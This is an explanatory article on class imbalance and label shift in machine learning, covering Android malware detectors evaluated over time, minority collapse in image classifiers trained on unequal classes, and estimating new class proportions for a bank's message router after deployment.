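| 90% | x₁ + x₂ = −0.20 | 0.98 | 0.54 | 0.17 |

Recall and the false-positive rate rise together because, as the decision boundary moves, more malware and more harmless apps fall on the side that gets flagged. When malware makes up 90% of the training set, the boundary is past the centre of the harmless cluster, and the detector flags more than half of all harmless apps.

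### The grid of training and test ratios

The next table gives the F1 scores of two real detectors. Pendlebury and colleagues trained them on apps from 2014 and tested them on apps from 2015 and 2016.

| Detector | Malware in training | F1 with 10% malware in test | F1 with 90% malware in test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drebin | 10% | 0.58 | 0.62 |
| Drebin | 90% | 0.45 | 0.94 |
| MaMaDroid | 10% | 0.32 | 0.33 |
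| MaMaDroid | 90% | 0.30 | 0.96 |

Each row follows one trained detector as the test ratio changes. Pendlebury and colleagues raised the share of malware in the test data by deleting harmless apps at random, so this is label shift by construction, and F1 changes only through precision. For a test share π, recall r and false-positive rate f,

F1 = 2πr / (πr + π + (1 − π)f)

Drebin trained on 10% malware gains little from the easier test because it misses about half of the malware, whatever the test ratio. With a recall of 0.48, its F1 could not exceed 0.65 even with perfect precision.

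When MaMaDroid is trained on 90% malware, its F1 score rises from 0.30 on a test set with 10% malware to 0.96 on one with 90%. Solving the F1 formula for both scores gives a recall of about 0.97 and a false-positive rate of about 0.50. MaMaDroid can therefore score 0.96 on the second test set while wrongly flagging half of the harmless apps. Flagging every app in that set would score 0.95.

Each column compares detectors trained at different malware ratios on the same test data. Drebin does better when trained on 10% malware than on 90% if the test data contains 10% malware, but worse if it contains 90%. A detector's top left and bottom right cells differ in both training and test ratios, and readers make roughly this kind of comparison when they compare published scores. MaMaDroid's published 0.99 came from data with 86% malware in both training and test.

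The assumed 10% malware share also affects precision, though less. Drebin trained at that ratio wrongly flagged 965 of roughly 65,000 harmless test apps, or about 1.5%. With that false-alarm rate and a recall of 0.48, its precision would be about 0.67 if 6% of apps were malware, 0.78 at 10% and 0.88 at 18.8%.

Kan, McFadden and colleagues (2024) repeated the grid in an extended version of *TESSERACT*, with 259,230 apps from 2014 to 2018. Drebin showed the same pattern. On a test set with 10% malware, it scored 0.47 when trained on 10% malware and 0.39 when trained on 90%. On a test set with 90% malware, it scored 0.53 when trained on 10% and 0.80 when trained on 90%. Small differences in this second grid deserve little weight, because it lists 0.36 for the neural network in a setting where the monthly results average 0.49.

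### Tuning the training ratio

If the training ratio is a free choice, developers can search for the one that gives the best result on a metric they care about. The procedure that Pendlebury and colleagues propose works as follows:

1. Split the training year by date. They used eight months for training and the last four for validation, with the share of malware in validation kept at its estimated real-world value.
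2. Train at the real-world ratio and record the chosen metric on the validation months.
3. Delete some harmless training apps so that the share of malware rises by a small step, such as five percentage points. Retrain, and record the metric and an error rate.
4. Keep the new ratio if the metric is the best so far and the error rate is within a limit. Then take the next step, up to 50% malware.
5. Train the final detector on the whole year at the winning ratio.

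The metric, called area under time, averages the monthly scores by dividing the area under their curve by the length of the period, so the first and last months count half as much as the others. The error limit depends on the goal. When tuning for recall, the false-positive rate can be at most 5%. When tuning for precision, the detector can miss at most 15% of malware. When tuning for F1, the overall error rate can be at most 10%, which is generous because a detector that never flagged anything would meet that limit when 10% of apps are malware.

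The table shows results on the 2015 and 2016 apps, with 10% malware in the test throughout.

| Detector | Malware in training | False alarms | Missed malware | All errors | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drebin | 10% | 965 | 3,851 | 4,816 | 0.75 | 0.48 | 0.58 |
| Drebin | 25% | 2,156 | 2,815 | 4,971 | 0.65 | 0.61 | 0.62 |
| Drebin | 50% | 3,728 | 1,793 | 5,521 | 0.58 | 0.74 | 0.64 |
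| MaMaDroid | 10% | 274 | 5,689 | 5,963 | 0.77 | 0.20 | 0.32 |
| MaMaDroid | 50% | 4,160 | 2,689 | 6,849 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.53 |
| Neural network | 10% | 968 | 3,291 | 4,259 | 0.78 | 0.53 | 0.64 |
| Neural network | 25% | 2,284 | 2,346 | 4,630 | 0.66 | 0.65 | 0.65 |

In the search, 25% was Drebin's best ratio for F1, although 50% was slightly better on the later apps. The best ratio for a detector does not seem to be fixed. With a larger dataset and a wider search, Kan and colleagues found that Drebin's best ratio was 55% when trained on apps from 2014 and 35% when trained on apps from 2015 or 2016.

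The error limit also gives less protection than it appears to, because the procedure checks it only on the validation months. When Kan and colleagues tuned Drebin for recall, the search chose a training set that was 95% malware. Over the next four years, the detector raised 48,891 false alarms on roughly 180,000 harmless apps, a rate of about 27% against a limit of 5%.

Tuning changes both the class ratio and the mix of harmless apps. When deleting harmless apps, the procedure gives priority to keeping those the detector is least sure about, so hard negatives make up a larger share of those that remain. An improvement could come from the new ratio, the new mix, or both. A comparison with random deletion at the same ratio would separate the two effects.

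### Should training data match deployment?

Pendlebury and colleagues advise training at the deployment ratio to minimize total errors, counting false positives and false negatives equally. The results support this. In the table above, all three detectors make the fewest total errors when trained on 10% malware. In the extended study, Drebin also makes the fewest at 10%, while the neural network makes almost as many errors at 20% (17,890) as at 10% (17,891).

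A different training ratio does better when one kind of error matters more than the other. When the share of malware in its training data rises from 10% to 50%, Drebin misses 2,058 fewer malicious apps but raises 2,763 more false alarms. This is a good trade if a miss does more than about 1.3 times as much harm as a false alarm, which seems likely for malware. F1 is also better at the higher malware ratios here, since it ignores the harmless apps that a detector correctly passes.

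However, lowering the original detector's threshold would also find more malware and raise more false alarms. For an ideal learner, changing the training ratio only adds a constant to the logits, so retraining and moving the threshold give the same result. In the two-feature example, the three lines are parallel, and a detector trained on 10% malware could reproduce the 50% line by lowering its logit threshold by 2.20. Retraining would gain nothing, and it would mean discarding eight of every nine harmless apps to get from 10% malware to 50%.

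Pendlebury and colleagues argue that retraining can do more than moving the threshold, because it changes the shape of the boundary instead of only shifting it. This could happen if the harmless apps form several clusters, since a straight line can't fit all of them equally well and deleting some of the apps may tilt it. But the published tables compare the retrained detectors with the originals at their default thresholds, so they cannot show whether the change in shape helped. Accepting fewer votes from the trees might have produced much of MaMaDroid's rise from 0.32 to 0.53, which looks like the strongest case for retraining, because the detector's recall at the original ratio was only 0.20.

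To compare the detectors fairly, developers would choose a new threshold for the original one on the same validation months, with the same metric and error limit, and then test both on later apps. If the retrained detector catches more malware at an equal false-positive rate, the new training data has improved the ranking. If not, developers can keep all their harmless apps in the training data and move the threshold.

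### New malware families

Malware comes in families of closely related variants. When researchers divide apps at random, as in cross-validation, variants of the same family end up in both the training and test data. A detector in use also has to classify malware from families that did not exist when it was trained. The next table isolates the effect of dates by keeping malware at 10% of both the training and test data and changing only how Pendlebury and colleagues divided the apps.

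| Division of the apps | Drebin F1 | MaMaDroid F1 |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 0.91 | 0.83 |
| Trained on newer apps, tested on older ones | 0.76 | 0.49 |
| Malware and harmless apps from different dates | 0.77 | 0.65 |
| Trained on older apps, tested on newer ones | 0.58 | 0.32 |

The class ratio is the same in every row, so it cannot have caused the drop from 0.91 to 0.58. A fall in recall at a fixed threshold is also evidence of a change in the malware itself, since nothing else can cause it.

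How much of MaMaDroid's decline from its published score appears due to class ratios rather than time depends on which is corrected first. With 90% malware in training and test, a random split gives a score of 0.97. Correcting the ratios first lowers this to 0.83, and then correcting the dates lowers it to 0.32, so time appears to cause most of the decline. Correcting the dates first lowers the score only to 0.96, so nearly all of the decline appears to come from the ratios. Labeling every app as malware scores 0.95 on this test, which leaves little room for new malware families to lower the score. Data with too much malware therefore hides the effect of time as well as inflating precision.

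Kan and colleagues trained Drebin on apps from 2014 and tested it over four years, keeping malware near 10% of each month's apps. Its average F1 fell from 0.72 in the first test year to 0.51 in the second and 0.39 in each of the next two. Over all four years, Drebin averaged 0.50 and the neural network 0.49, although the neural network had seemed more durable in the original study.

Labeling new apps helps much more than changing the training ratio. In the original study, tuning the ratio raised Drebin's two-year F1 from 0.58 to 0.62. Adding labels for the 1% of new apps with the least confident predictions (709 apps) raised it to 0.71. Retraining every month on all new apps raised it to 0.82, and also tuning the ratio added only about 0.01.

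Newer studies have kept the basic design. *Benchmarking Android Malware Detection* (2025) uses sliding time windows with a fixed class ratio, and *REPLICANT* (2026), a study of how malware evades detectors, uses about 10% malware and tests in time order. In *Beyond the TESSERACT* (2025), Chow, D'Onghia and colleagues found that the three conditions are not enough. They ran five detectors on two datasets that meet all three conditions and cover the same years, and every detector had a higher F1 on one dataset than on the other.

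The datasets contain different mixes of malware. The easier one counts an app as malware only if at least 15 antivirus engines flag it, while the harder one requires four. Malware that many engines recognise may be easier to detect. In the harder dataset, new malware families steadily replace those seen in training, but the easier one shows no clear trend.

Chow and colleagues also question ordering apps by the creation date stored in their code, as both the harder dataset and the original *TESSERACT* study do. Pendlebury and colleagues had checked this date against VirusTotal's record for 25,000 apps and found that the two agreed. But attackers can easily change the stored date, and old malware often returns years later. When Chow and colleagues applied the same sampling procedure to 2019 and 2025 snapshots of AndroZoo, the later samples contained more malware from families already present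 in the training year. They recommend using the date on which an app appeared in a market, which is closer to what a detector screening that market would receive.

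## Image classifiers trained on very unequal classes

The Android detectors used a fixed set of features for each app, so changing the class ratio in the training data could change the decision boundary but not the features. A deep image network learns its features and its boundary together. If one class has 5,000 training images and another has 50, the imbalance could distort only the last layer or the embeddings as well. Developers can retrain the last layer on a small balanced dataset with little compute, but if the embeddings are distorted, they may have to retrain the whole network.

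Researchers who study class imbalance in image classifiers usually train on classes of unequal size and test on equal ones. Their accuracy figures therefore apply to a deployment in which the classes that were rare in training are as common as the others.

### Neural collapse in balanced training

The last layer of a network with K classes holds a classifier vector w_k for each class k. For an image with embedding h, the score for class k is the dot product w_k · h. These scores are again logits, because the difference between two of them is the log-odds of one class against the other. Training minimises the cross-entropy loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the network gives the correct class.

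In 2020, Papyan, Han and Donoho described neural collapse, a pattern that appears when training continues long after the network classifies every training image correctly. If the classes are equal in size, the embeddings of each class gather at a single point, the class mean. Measured from their common centre, the class means have equal lengths and are separated by equal angles that are as large as possible. Each classifier vector points in the same direction as its class mean.

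A short calculation gives the size of the angle. If K vectors of length 1 have the same cosine c between every pair, the squared length of their sum is K + K(K − 1)c. This can't be negative, so c is at least −1/(K − 1). The minimum is −1 for two classes, whose vectors point in opposite directions, and −0.11 for ten classes, an angle of 96°.

### The layer-peeled model

Nobody has been able to prove much about a whole deep network, because its layers interact in complicated ways. Fang, He and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring Deep Neural Networks via Layer-Peeled Model*, simplified the problem by keeping only the last layer. They treated the embedding of each training image as a free variable, as though the lower layers could place any image anywhere. Write h_{k,i} for the embedding of image i in class k, n_k for the number of images in that class and N for the total. The model chooses all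 the embeddings and classifier vectors to minimise the average loss

(1/N) Σ_k Σ_i loss(w_1 · h_{k,i}, …, w_K · h_{k,i}; correct class k)

under two limits on length:

(1/K) Σ_k |w_k|² ≤ E_W

(1/K) Σ_k (1/n_k) Σ_i |h_{k,i}|² ≤ E_H

The limits stand in for weight decay, a penalty on large weights that developers commonly add in training. Without the limits, the model could always reduce the loss further by making the vectors longer. Fang and colleagues prove that when the classes are equal in size, every solution with the lowest possible loss has the geometry of neural collapse, so the simplified model reproduces what Papyan, Han and Donoho saw in real networks.

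Large classes dominate because the loss is an average over images, while the limits are averages over classes. Suppose seven classes have 5,000 images each and three have 50. The three small classes contribute only 0.4% of the terms in the loss, but their classifier vectors count as much toward the length limit as any others. Adding a little length to a large class's vector improves the scores of 100 times as many images as adding it to a small class's vector, so the best solution gives most of the length and separation to the large classes.

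### Minority collapse

Fang and colleagues solved the model numerically for ten classes, some large and some small. As the imbalance ratio R (the size of a large class divided by the size of a small one) rises, the classifier vectors of the small classes move closer together. At some finite R they become identical, which Fang and colleagues call minority collapse. Any image then gets the same score for all the small classes, so the network can only guess among them. Stronger weight decay lowers the R at which this happens.

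They then looked for the effect in real networks, using two standard designs, VGG and ResNet18. They trained on FashionMNIST and CIFAR10, which each have ten categories, with 6,000 clothing images per category in the first and 5,000 small photographs per category in the second. They kept all the images in three, five or seven of the categories and a random fraction 1/R of the images in the others, and trained each network for 350 passes through the data. The average cosine between the small-class vectors rose with R and eventually reached 1, as the model predicts.

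The next table shows the VGG networks' accuracy on all ten categories. The last row is for networks trained without any images of the small classes.

| R | CIFAR10, 3 large classes | CIFAR10, 7 large classes | FashionMNIST, 3 large classes | FashionMNIST, 7 large classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 88.6% | 88.6% | 93.0% | 93.0% |
| 10 | 65.6% | 80.4% | 87.1% | 92.0% |
| 100 | 30.9% | 64.5% | 73.5% | 88.0% |
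| 1,000 | 28.5% | 61.8% | 40.1% | 69.1% |
| Infinite | 28.3% | 61.4% | 29.4% | 63.9% |

Most of the loss in test accuracy on CIFAR10 occurs before the vectors collapse. With three large classes and R = 100, the network has 50 training images of each small class, yet its test accuracy is hardly better than that of a network trained on none. It still classifies every training image correctly, which it could not do if the small classes had identical scores. At R = 1,000, the training accuracy is 99.80%, or about 30 errors among 15,035 images. The seven small classes have 35 images in total, and a fully collapsed network that gave them all the same small-class label would get 30 wrong.

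Complete collapse can require extreme ratios. With seven large classes, ResNet18 reached it at R = 5,000 on CIFAR10 and R = 3,000 on FashionMNIST, which leaves one or two images in each small class. For most applications, the gradual narrowing of the angles is probably more relevant than complete collapse.

A test set with the same class proportions as the training set would hide poor accuracy on the small classes. The CIFAR10 network with three large classes and R = 1,000 is 28.5% accurate on a test set with classes of equal size. If nearly all its correct answers come from the large classes, it classifies about 95% of their images correctly, and it would be about 95% accurate on data where the small classes are as rare as in training.

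In these experiments a higher R also means fewer images of the small classes, so scarcity alone could explain the lower accuracy. Fang and colleagues therefore ran a second test in which each small class always had five or six images. When they raised R from 1 to 1,000 by adding images only to the large classes, accuracy on the small classes still fell. The logit offset described in the first section explains part of this drop, since the networks labelled many small-class images as large classes.

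### Angles and lengths before collapse

Thrampoulidis, Kini and colleagues (2022), in *Imbalance Trouble*, worked out the geometry of embeddings and classifier vectors at class ratios where the network still fits all its training data. They looked for the shortest embeddings and classifier vectors that give the correct class a score at least 1 higher than every other class on every training image. The regularised model approaches the same solution as the penalty on length goes to zero.

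Whatever the ratio, the best solution gives each image a score of 1 − 1/K for its own class and −1/K for each of the others. The scores on the training images therefore don't show any imbalance, but the vectors that produce them do. If half of the classes are large, and s stands for √((R + 1)/2), the cosines between classifier vectors are

two large classes: (s − 2√R) / (s + (K − 2)√R)

two small classes: (s − 2) / (s + K − 2)

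Both equal −1/(K − 1) when R = 1. The second is a simplified form of the published formula. The table gives values for ten classes, including the angles between the small classes' embeddings, which follow from the same solution.

| R | Angle between large-class classifier vectors | Angle between small-class classifier vectors | Length of large-class vectors relative to small | Angle between small-class embeddings |
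|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 96° | 96° | 1.0 | 96° |
| 10 | 98° | 88° | 1.6 | 101° |
| 100 | 99° | 70° | 2.4 | 103° |
| 1,000 | 99° | 48° | 3.0 | 104° |

The classifier vectors of the small classes move closer together, while their embeddings move slightly apart. Their embeddings also become longer than those of the large classes (2.9 times as long at R = 100), which makes up for their shorter classifier vectors. The small classes therefore remain easy to distinguish by their embeddings on the training images, and most of the crowding is in the last layer.

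Thrampoulidis and colleagues trained ResNet18 and VGG13 on CIFAR10, FashionMNIST and MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, at ratios up to 100. They kept the total at 25,250 images so that only the ratio changed. The networks moved towards the predicted geometry during training and were always closer to it than to the equal-angle pattern. The match was worse at R = 100, and worse for embeddings than for classifier vectors, so the last column of the table is less certain than the others.

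Weight decay also matters more when classes are unequal. For equal classes, the best solution has the same shape at any strength of weight decay. Thrampoulidis and colleagues prove that for three or more unequal classes, no fixed strength gives exactly the geometry in the table. This sensitivity can disappear if the network's features are frozen. Thrampoulidis and colleagues also show that a single linear layer, trained on inputs at right angles to each other, has a solution of the same shape at any strength of weight decay and any class ratio. The dependence on weight decay comes from learning the features and the last layer together.

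### Where the collapse threshold lies

Fang and colleagues proved that the small-class vectors converge as R goes to infinity, but they found the finite threshold only numerically. Hong and Ling (2023), in *Neural Collapse for Unconstrained Feature Model under Cross-entropy Loss with Imbalanced Data*, derived it for a version of the model that penalises length instead of limiting it. Write λ_W and λ_H for the penalties on classifier vectors and embeddings, and n for the number of images in each small class. The small classes collapse once

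N √(λ_W λ_H) ≥ √n

Adding images to the large classes raises N but not n, so eventually it triggers the collapse. Hong and Ling tested the formula with ResNet18 on CIFAR10, using five large classes, five small classes with 100 images each, and √(λ_W λ_H) = 0.005. The formula predicts a threshold of N = 2,000 total images, or 300 in each large class. The trained networks collapsed at about that point, when the large classes were only three times the size of the small ones.

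A ratio of 3 may not be dangerous in other networks, because the penalties here were unusually strong. In other experiments, Hong and Ling used λ_W = 0.001 and λ_H = 0.000001. With those values and the same 100 images per small class, the threshold ratio would be about 630. They also penalised the embeddings directly and turned off ordinary weight decay so that the network would match the model. Most networks have no such penalty, so developers can't just put their own weight decay into the formula. The theory was less accurate about the point where all ten classes collapse together, which happened at weaker penalties than predicted.

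Hong and Ling also found that the effect of imbalance weakens as the dataset grows. They increased the large classes from 500 to 5,500 images while keeping them twice the size of the small ones. As they did so, the angles in ResNet18's predictions moved towards the equal-angle pattern. According to their proof, the remaining difference shrinks at least as fast as 1/log N, a bound that only halves when going from a thousand images to a million.

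This finding assumes that the penalties weaken as the data grows, because Hong and Ling held N √(λ_W λ_H) constant. If the penalties stay fixed, more data at the same ratio can cause a collapse. One example has five large and five small classes at a ratio of 2, with √(λ_W λ_H) = 0.005. With 100 images in each small class, the left side of the threshold formula is 7.5 and the right side is 10, so the classes stay distinct. With 200 images, the two sides are 15 and 14.1, and the classes collapse. This happens because the total penalty on embeddings grows with the number of images while the loss is an average, so a fixed penalty weight has a stronger effect.

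### Detectors with only two classes

Minority collapse makes small classes indistinguishable from each other, so it can't occur in a phishing filter or malware detector with one rare class and one common class. Thrampoulidis and colleagues show that with two classes, the geometry is symmetric at any ratio of class sizes as the regularization penalty approaches zero. With an ordinary penalty, imbalance still moves the decision boundary.

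Dang, Tran and colleagues (2024), in *Neural Collapse for Cross-entropy Class-Imbalanced Learning with Unconstrained ReLU Features Model*, derived formulas that show by how much. Many networks pass their embeddings through a function called ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, so Dang and colleagues required every coordinate of an embedding to be zero or more. In the best solution, the class means are all at right angles to each other whatever the class sizes. The correct class k beats each other class by a margin of

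M_k = ln[(K − 1) × (√n_k / (N √((K − 1)λ_W λ_H / K)) − 1)]

This applies as long as the result is positive. Otherwise, the class mean shrinks to zero and the network cannot recognise the class. Six-layer networks, VGG11 and ResNet18 came close to the predicted geometry on image sets including CIFAR10 and CIFAR100.

Larger classes have larger margins. Suppose a detector has 5,000 negative and 50 positive training images, with penalty strengths λ_W = 0.0001 and λ_H = 0.00001, which Dang and colleagues used in some experiments. The margins are 6.4 for the negative class and 4.1 for the positive. The score difference changes linearly from one margin to the other along the straight line between the two class means, so the boundary is 4.1/(4.1 + 6.4), or 39%, of the way from the positive mean to the negative mean. If both penalties were 100 times weaker, it would be at 44%. The boundary moves toward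 the midpoint as the penalties weaken, which agrees with the symmetric result of Thrampoulidis and colleagues, but it moves slowly.

The shift matters because new images don't collapse onto the class means as training images do. Hong and Ling cite experiments on MNIST, FashionMNIST and CIFAR10 in which test embeddings stayed spread out. A class with few training images may be more spread out, since the network was trained on fewer examples of how its members vary.

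Suppose the class means are 1 unit apart and test embeddings are normally distributed along the line between them, with a standard deviation of 0.3 for positives and 0.2 for negatives. A boundary 0.39 from the positive mean misses 9.7% of positives and flags 0.11% of negatives. A boundary 0.60 from the positive mean misclassifies 2.3% of each class.

The second boundary is better if the classes are equally common in deployment. If positives stay at 1%, the second boundary's precision is only 0.30, compared with 0.89 for the first. An apparent bias against the rare class can therefore be useful when that class is still rare in deployment. Neither boundary would work well if the positives had a standard deviation of 1, because the embeddings would then overlap too much.

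### Oversampling and reweighting

The simplest remedy is to repeat the images of the small classes during training. Fang and colleagues prove that, in the layer-peeled model, repeating each of these images w times has the same effect as having w times as many. Repeating them R times should restore the equal angles completely.

This was tested on FashionMNIST with six images in each small class and R = 1,000. The table compares no repetition with the best of four rates: 1, 10, 100 and 1,000.

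| Network | Large classes | Small-class accuracy before | Small-class accuracy after | Overall accuracy before | Overall accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG11 | 3 | 15.3% | 41.1% | 40.1% | 58.3% |
| VGG11 | 5 | 20.3% | 57.2% | 57.6% | 76.2% |
| VGG11 | 7 | 17.0% | 30.5% | 69.1% | 73.4% |
| ResNet18 | 3 | 30.7% | 37.9% | 50.9% | 55.9% |
| ResNet18 | 5 | 34.3% | 53.5% | 64.9% | 74.6% |
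| ResNet18 | 7 | 5.5% | 8.1% | 66.1% | 67.1% |

These gains are somewhat optimistic. Fang and colleagues chose the repetition rate with the best test accuracy, and one of the four rates was no repetition, so the reported result could not be worse than training without it. Elsewhere they report overall accuracies of 45.5% and 58.0% for ResNet18 with three and five large classes at the same ratio, which are five to seven points below the "before" figures here. The smaller improvements may therefore be within the variation between runs, but the VGG11 gains of 26 and 37 points on the small classes are much harder to explain by such variation.

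The model predicts a perfectly symmetric last layer at an oversampling rate of 1,000, but that rate never gave the best results. Equal angles on the training images are evidently not enough for the network to recognise new ones, since a network trained thousands of times on the same six photographs of coats can learn to recognise those photographs without learning what other coats look like.

Loss reweighting leaves the dataset unchanged and multiplies the loss on each rare-class image by a weight. It minimises the same quantity as oversampling, but its updates vary more in size. With a weight of 1,000, a rare image appears once and causes a step 1,000 times larger than usual, while oversampling spreads the same influence over 1,000 ordinary steps. Fang and colleagues calculate that the variance of the updates can be larger by a factor roughly equal to the weight, which may explain why oversampling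 tends to be more stable.

Reweighting has another weakness in networks that train for a long time. In 2019, Byrd and Lipton reported in *What Is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?* that weights affect a network early in training, but that the effect fades as training continues. A small example shows why. Put the rare class at x = 1 and the common class at x = −1, give each input the score ax + b, and multiply the rare class's loss by 100. When a is large, the total loss is close to

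100 e^−(a + b) + e^−(a − b)

The value of b that minimises this is ½ ln 100, or 2.3, whatever a is. The boundary is at x = −b/a, so the weight moves it from 0 to −0.23 when a is 10, but only to −0.05 when a is 50. Because the classes don't overlap, training can keep reducing the loss by increasing a, and the weight has less and less effect on the boundary. Weight decay stops a from growing, which fits Byrd and Lipton's finding that weight decay restores some of the weight's effect. Stopping training early would also help.

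### Logit adjustment

Developers can also leave training as it is and correct the scores afterwards. Menon, Jayasumana and colleagues proposed this in *Long-Tail Learning via Logit Adjustment*, which appeared in 2020. If class k makes up a share π_k of the training data, the network chooses the class with the largest value of

w_k · h − τ ln π_k

With τ = 1, this is prior correction for a deployment in which all classes are equally common. A class with 50 training images gains ln 100 ≈ 4.6 relative to one with 5,000. For a deployment with class shares π′_k, developers would also add ln π′_k.

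The full correction (τ = 1) can move the boundary too far. In the two-class detector with margins of 6.4 and 4.1, it moves the boundary from 39% to 83% of the way from the positive mean to the negative mean. If the two classes are equally common in deployment and their test embeddings are equally spread out, the best boundary is at the midpoint, which corresponds to τ = 0.25. The model is simplified, but this example shows why developers should choose τ on labelled validation data that matches the deployment proportions.

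Menon and colleagues also describe a training version, which adds τ ln π_k to the scores before computing the loss. This encourages a larger margin on rare classes. In the one-feature example above, however, adding a constant to the scores is equivalent to weighting the loss when a is large, so its effect fades in the same way.

Adjustments of this kind cannot undo minority collapse, because two small classes with the same size and identical classifier vectors receive the same correction, so their scores stay tied.

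### Whether the damage is only in the last layer

In *Decoupling Representation and Classifier for Long-Tailed Recognition* (2020), Kang, Xie and colleagues argued that class imbalance may not prevent a network from learning good features. They first trained the whole network on the data in its natural proportions. They then froze the features and retrained only the last layer, sampling each class equally often. This improved recognition of rare classes compared with training everything together, and they concluded that adjusting the last layer could provide most of the benefit.

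They also tried rescaling the classifier vectors to reduce the advantage of the longer ones. The geometry described by Thrampoulidis and colleagues suggests that this would only partly help. With ten classes and R = 100, equal lengths would remove the large classes' 2.4-fold advantage, but the angle between small-class vectors would still be 70°, compared with 99° between large-class vectors. Retraining the last layer can change the angles as well as the lengths.

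At moderate imbalance ratios, the geometric results mostly support Kang and colleagues. The embeddings of each class still gather at one point. The small-class means stay well apart in the solution of Thrampoulidis and colleagues and at right angles in that of Dang and colleagues. The classifier vectors, however, crowd together. Imbalance also changes the lengths of the embeddings, but a new last layer can compensate for that.

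Beyond the collapse threshold, the same theory contradicts the claim. In Hong and Ling's model, the small classes' embeddings merge, as do their scores, and in Dang and colleagues' model, the small classes' means all shrink to zero. A new last layer can't separate classes whose embeddings are identical. Developers would have to change the features, for example by retraining the network with less weight decay or with oversampling.

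These models treat each training embedding as a free variable, so they contain no rule for where to place a new image. This is a large omission, because the CIFAR10 network with three large classes and R = 100 separated all its training images but scored only 30.9% on the test. Its features for the small classes might have been poor, or its last layer might have assigned well-separated test embeddings to the large classes. Fang and colleagues did not retrain the last layer, so their results fit both explanations.

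Fang and colleagues examined the angles between classifier vectors in the published VGG19 and ResNet152 networks, which were trained on ImageNet's 1,000 categories of unequal size. Equally spaced vectors would all be almost exactly 90° apart. The actual angles ranged from 43° to 103° in VGG19 and from 37° to 102° in ResNet152, although most were within a few degrees of each other. They take this as evidence that neural collapse does not occur in imbalanced training. But ImageNet also contains many similar categories, such as dog breeds, and their vectors might be close together even if every category had the same number of images.

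Developers can test whether class imbalance has harmed their network's features by training two copies, one on all the data and one on a balanced subset that keeps every rare-class image and discards most of the common ones. They then freeze both copies, fit a new last layer to each using the same separate set of balanced, labelled images, and compare them on the same balanced test images. If the copy trained on all the data does at least as well on the rare classes, the extra common images have not damaged the features, and retraining the last layer is enough. If it does worse, the imbalance has harmed the features, and the developers should change how they train the whole network.

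## Text classifiers whose class frequencies change after deployment

Logit adjustment can fit an image classifier to new class proportions only if its developers know those proportions. Operators often have thousands of new inputs and no labels. *Typed Decision Models under Prevalence Shift and Label Budgets* (Iqbal, Nasim and Saleem, 2026) describes a bank whose classifier routes customer messages by topic and passes a message to a human when its confidence is below 90%. The bank chose that threshold when one message in ten was a complaint. After a service outage, four in ten are complaints, and nobody has labelled the new messages.

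Suppose, for simplicity, that the router only separates complaints from everything else. On 1,000 labelled messages from before the outage, it flagged 80 of the 100 complaints and 90 of the 900 other messages, so its recall is 0.80 and its false-positive rate is 0.10. Complaints made up 47% of the flagged messages and 2.4% of the rest. If the outage has changed only the number of complaints, which is label shift, those shares are now 84% and 13%. The bank can calculate the new shares only if it knows the new base rate.

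### Working back from the flag rate

Counting flags gives the wrong answer. The router flags 17% of messages when 10% are complaints, and 38% when 40% are. But the flag rate is a weighted average of recall and the false-positive rate:

flag rate = base rate × recall + (1 − base rate) × false-positive rate

Solving for the base rate gives

base rate = (flag rate − false-positive rate) / (recall − false-positive rate)

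Before the outage, this is (0.17 − 0.10)/(0.80 − 0.10) = 0.10. Afterwards it is (0.38 − 0.10)/0.70 = 0.40, with no new labels.

With more topics, there is one such equation for each. The share of messages that the router assigns to "lost card" is the sum, over all true topics, of each topic's share times the rate at which its messages are assigned to "lost card". Those rates come from the confusion matrix, a table that counts labelled messages by true and predicted class, and solving the equations means inverting the matrix of rates. Inversion is impossible if two topics produce the same pattern of predictions, and unreliable if the patterns are nearly the same. Lipton, Wang and Smola popularised the method for neural networks in 2018 as Black Box Shift Learning. It doesn't need accurate probabilities from the classifier, because it uses error rates measured on labelled data.

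The estimate becomes unstable when the class is rare. The next table shows how the estimate changes if the bank's measured false-positive rate is off by one percentage point in either direction.

| True base rate | Flag rate | Estimate using 0.09 | Estimate using 0.10 | Estimate using 0.11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 0.380 | 40.8% | 40.0% | 39.1% |
| 10% | 0.170 | 11.3% | 10.0% | 8.7% |
| 1% | 0.107 | 2.4% | 1.0% | −0.4% |
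| 0.1% | 0.1007 | 1.5% | 0.1% | −1.3% |

An error of one percentage point is ordinary, since that is the standard error of a false-positive rate measured on 900 messages. It shifts the estimate by about one point in every row, which hardly matters at a 40% base rate but is larger than the base rate itself at 1%. To reduce the estimate's standard error to 0.1 points at a 1% base rate, the bank would need about 180,000 labelled messages that are not complaints. For a common class, the recall estimate matters more. The bank measured recall on only 100 complaints, with a standard error of 0.04, which adds 2.3 points of uncertainty at a 40% base rate and 0.06 points at 1%.

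Implementations usually replace negative estimates with zero. A regularised version of the method also pulls the estimates towards the old proportions, which makes them steadier but biases them when the shift is large.

### Expectation-maximisation

Saerens and colleagues, whose prior correction appears in the first section, also proposed a way to estimate the new proportions from the classifier's probabilities. Their expectation-maximisation procedure, EM for short, has four steps:

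1. Take the class proportions in the training data as the first guess.
2. Apply prior correction to the probabilities of every new message, using the current guess as the new base rate.
3. Average the corrected probabilities. This average is the next guess.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the guess stops changing.

Suppose the router gives each flagged message a complaint probability of 0.471 and every other message 0.024, the shares measured before the outage. It flags 38 of 100 new messages.

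On the first pass, the guess equals the training proportion of 10%, so prior correction leaves the probabilities unchanged. Their average is 0.38 × 0.471 + 0.62 × 0.024 = 0.194.

On the second pass, the odds of a complaint have risen from 0.111 (a base rate of 10%) to 0.240 (19.4%), so the procedure multiplies every message's odds by 2.16. A flagged message's odds rise from 0.89 to 1.92, which is a probability of 0.658, and an unflagged message's probability becomes 0.051. The new average probability across all messages is 0.281.

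| Pass | Guess going in | Flagged message | Unflagged message | New guess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.0% | 0.471 | 0.024 | 19.4% |
| 2 | 19.4% | 0.658 | 0.051 | 28.1% |
| At convergence | 40.0% | 0.842 | 0.129 | 40.0% |

The guess reaches 39.6% after seven passes and settles at 40%, the same estimate the confusion matrix gave. This is the base rate that makes the observed outputs most probable. *Maximum Likelihood with Bias-Corrected Calibration is Hard-To-Beat at Label Shift Adaptation* (Alexandari, Kundaje and Shrikumar, 2019) proved that the log-likelihood is concave, so the procedure can't get stuck at a lower peak. It also produces the corrected probabilities without retraining the model.

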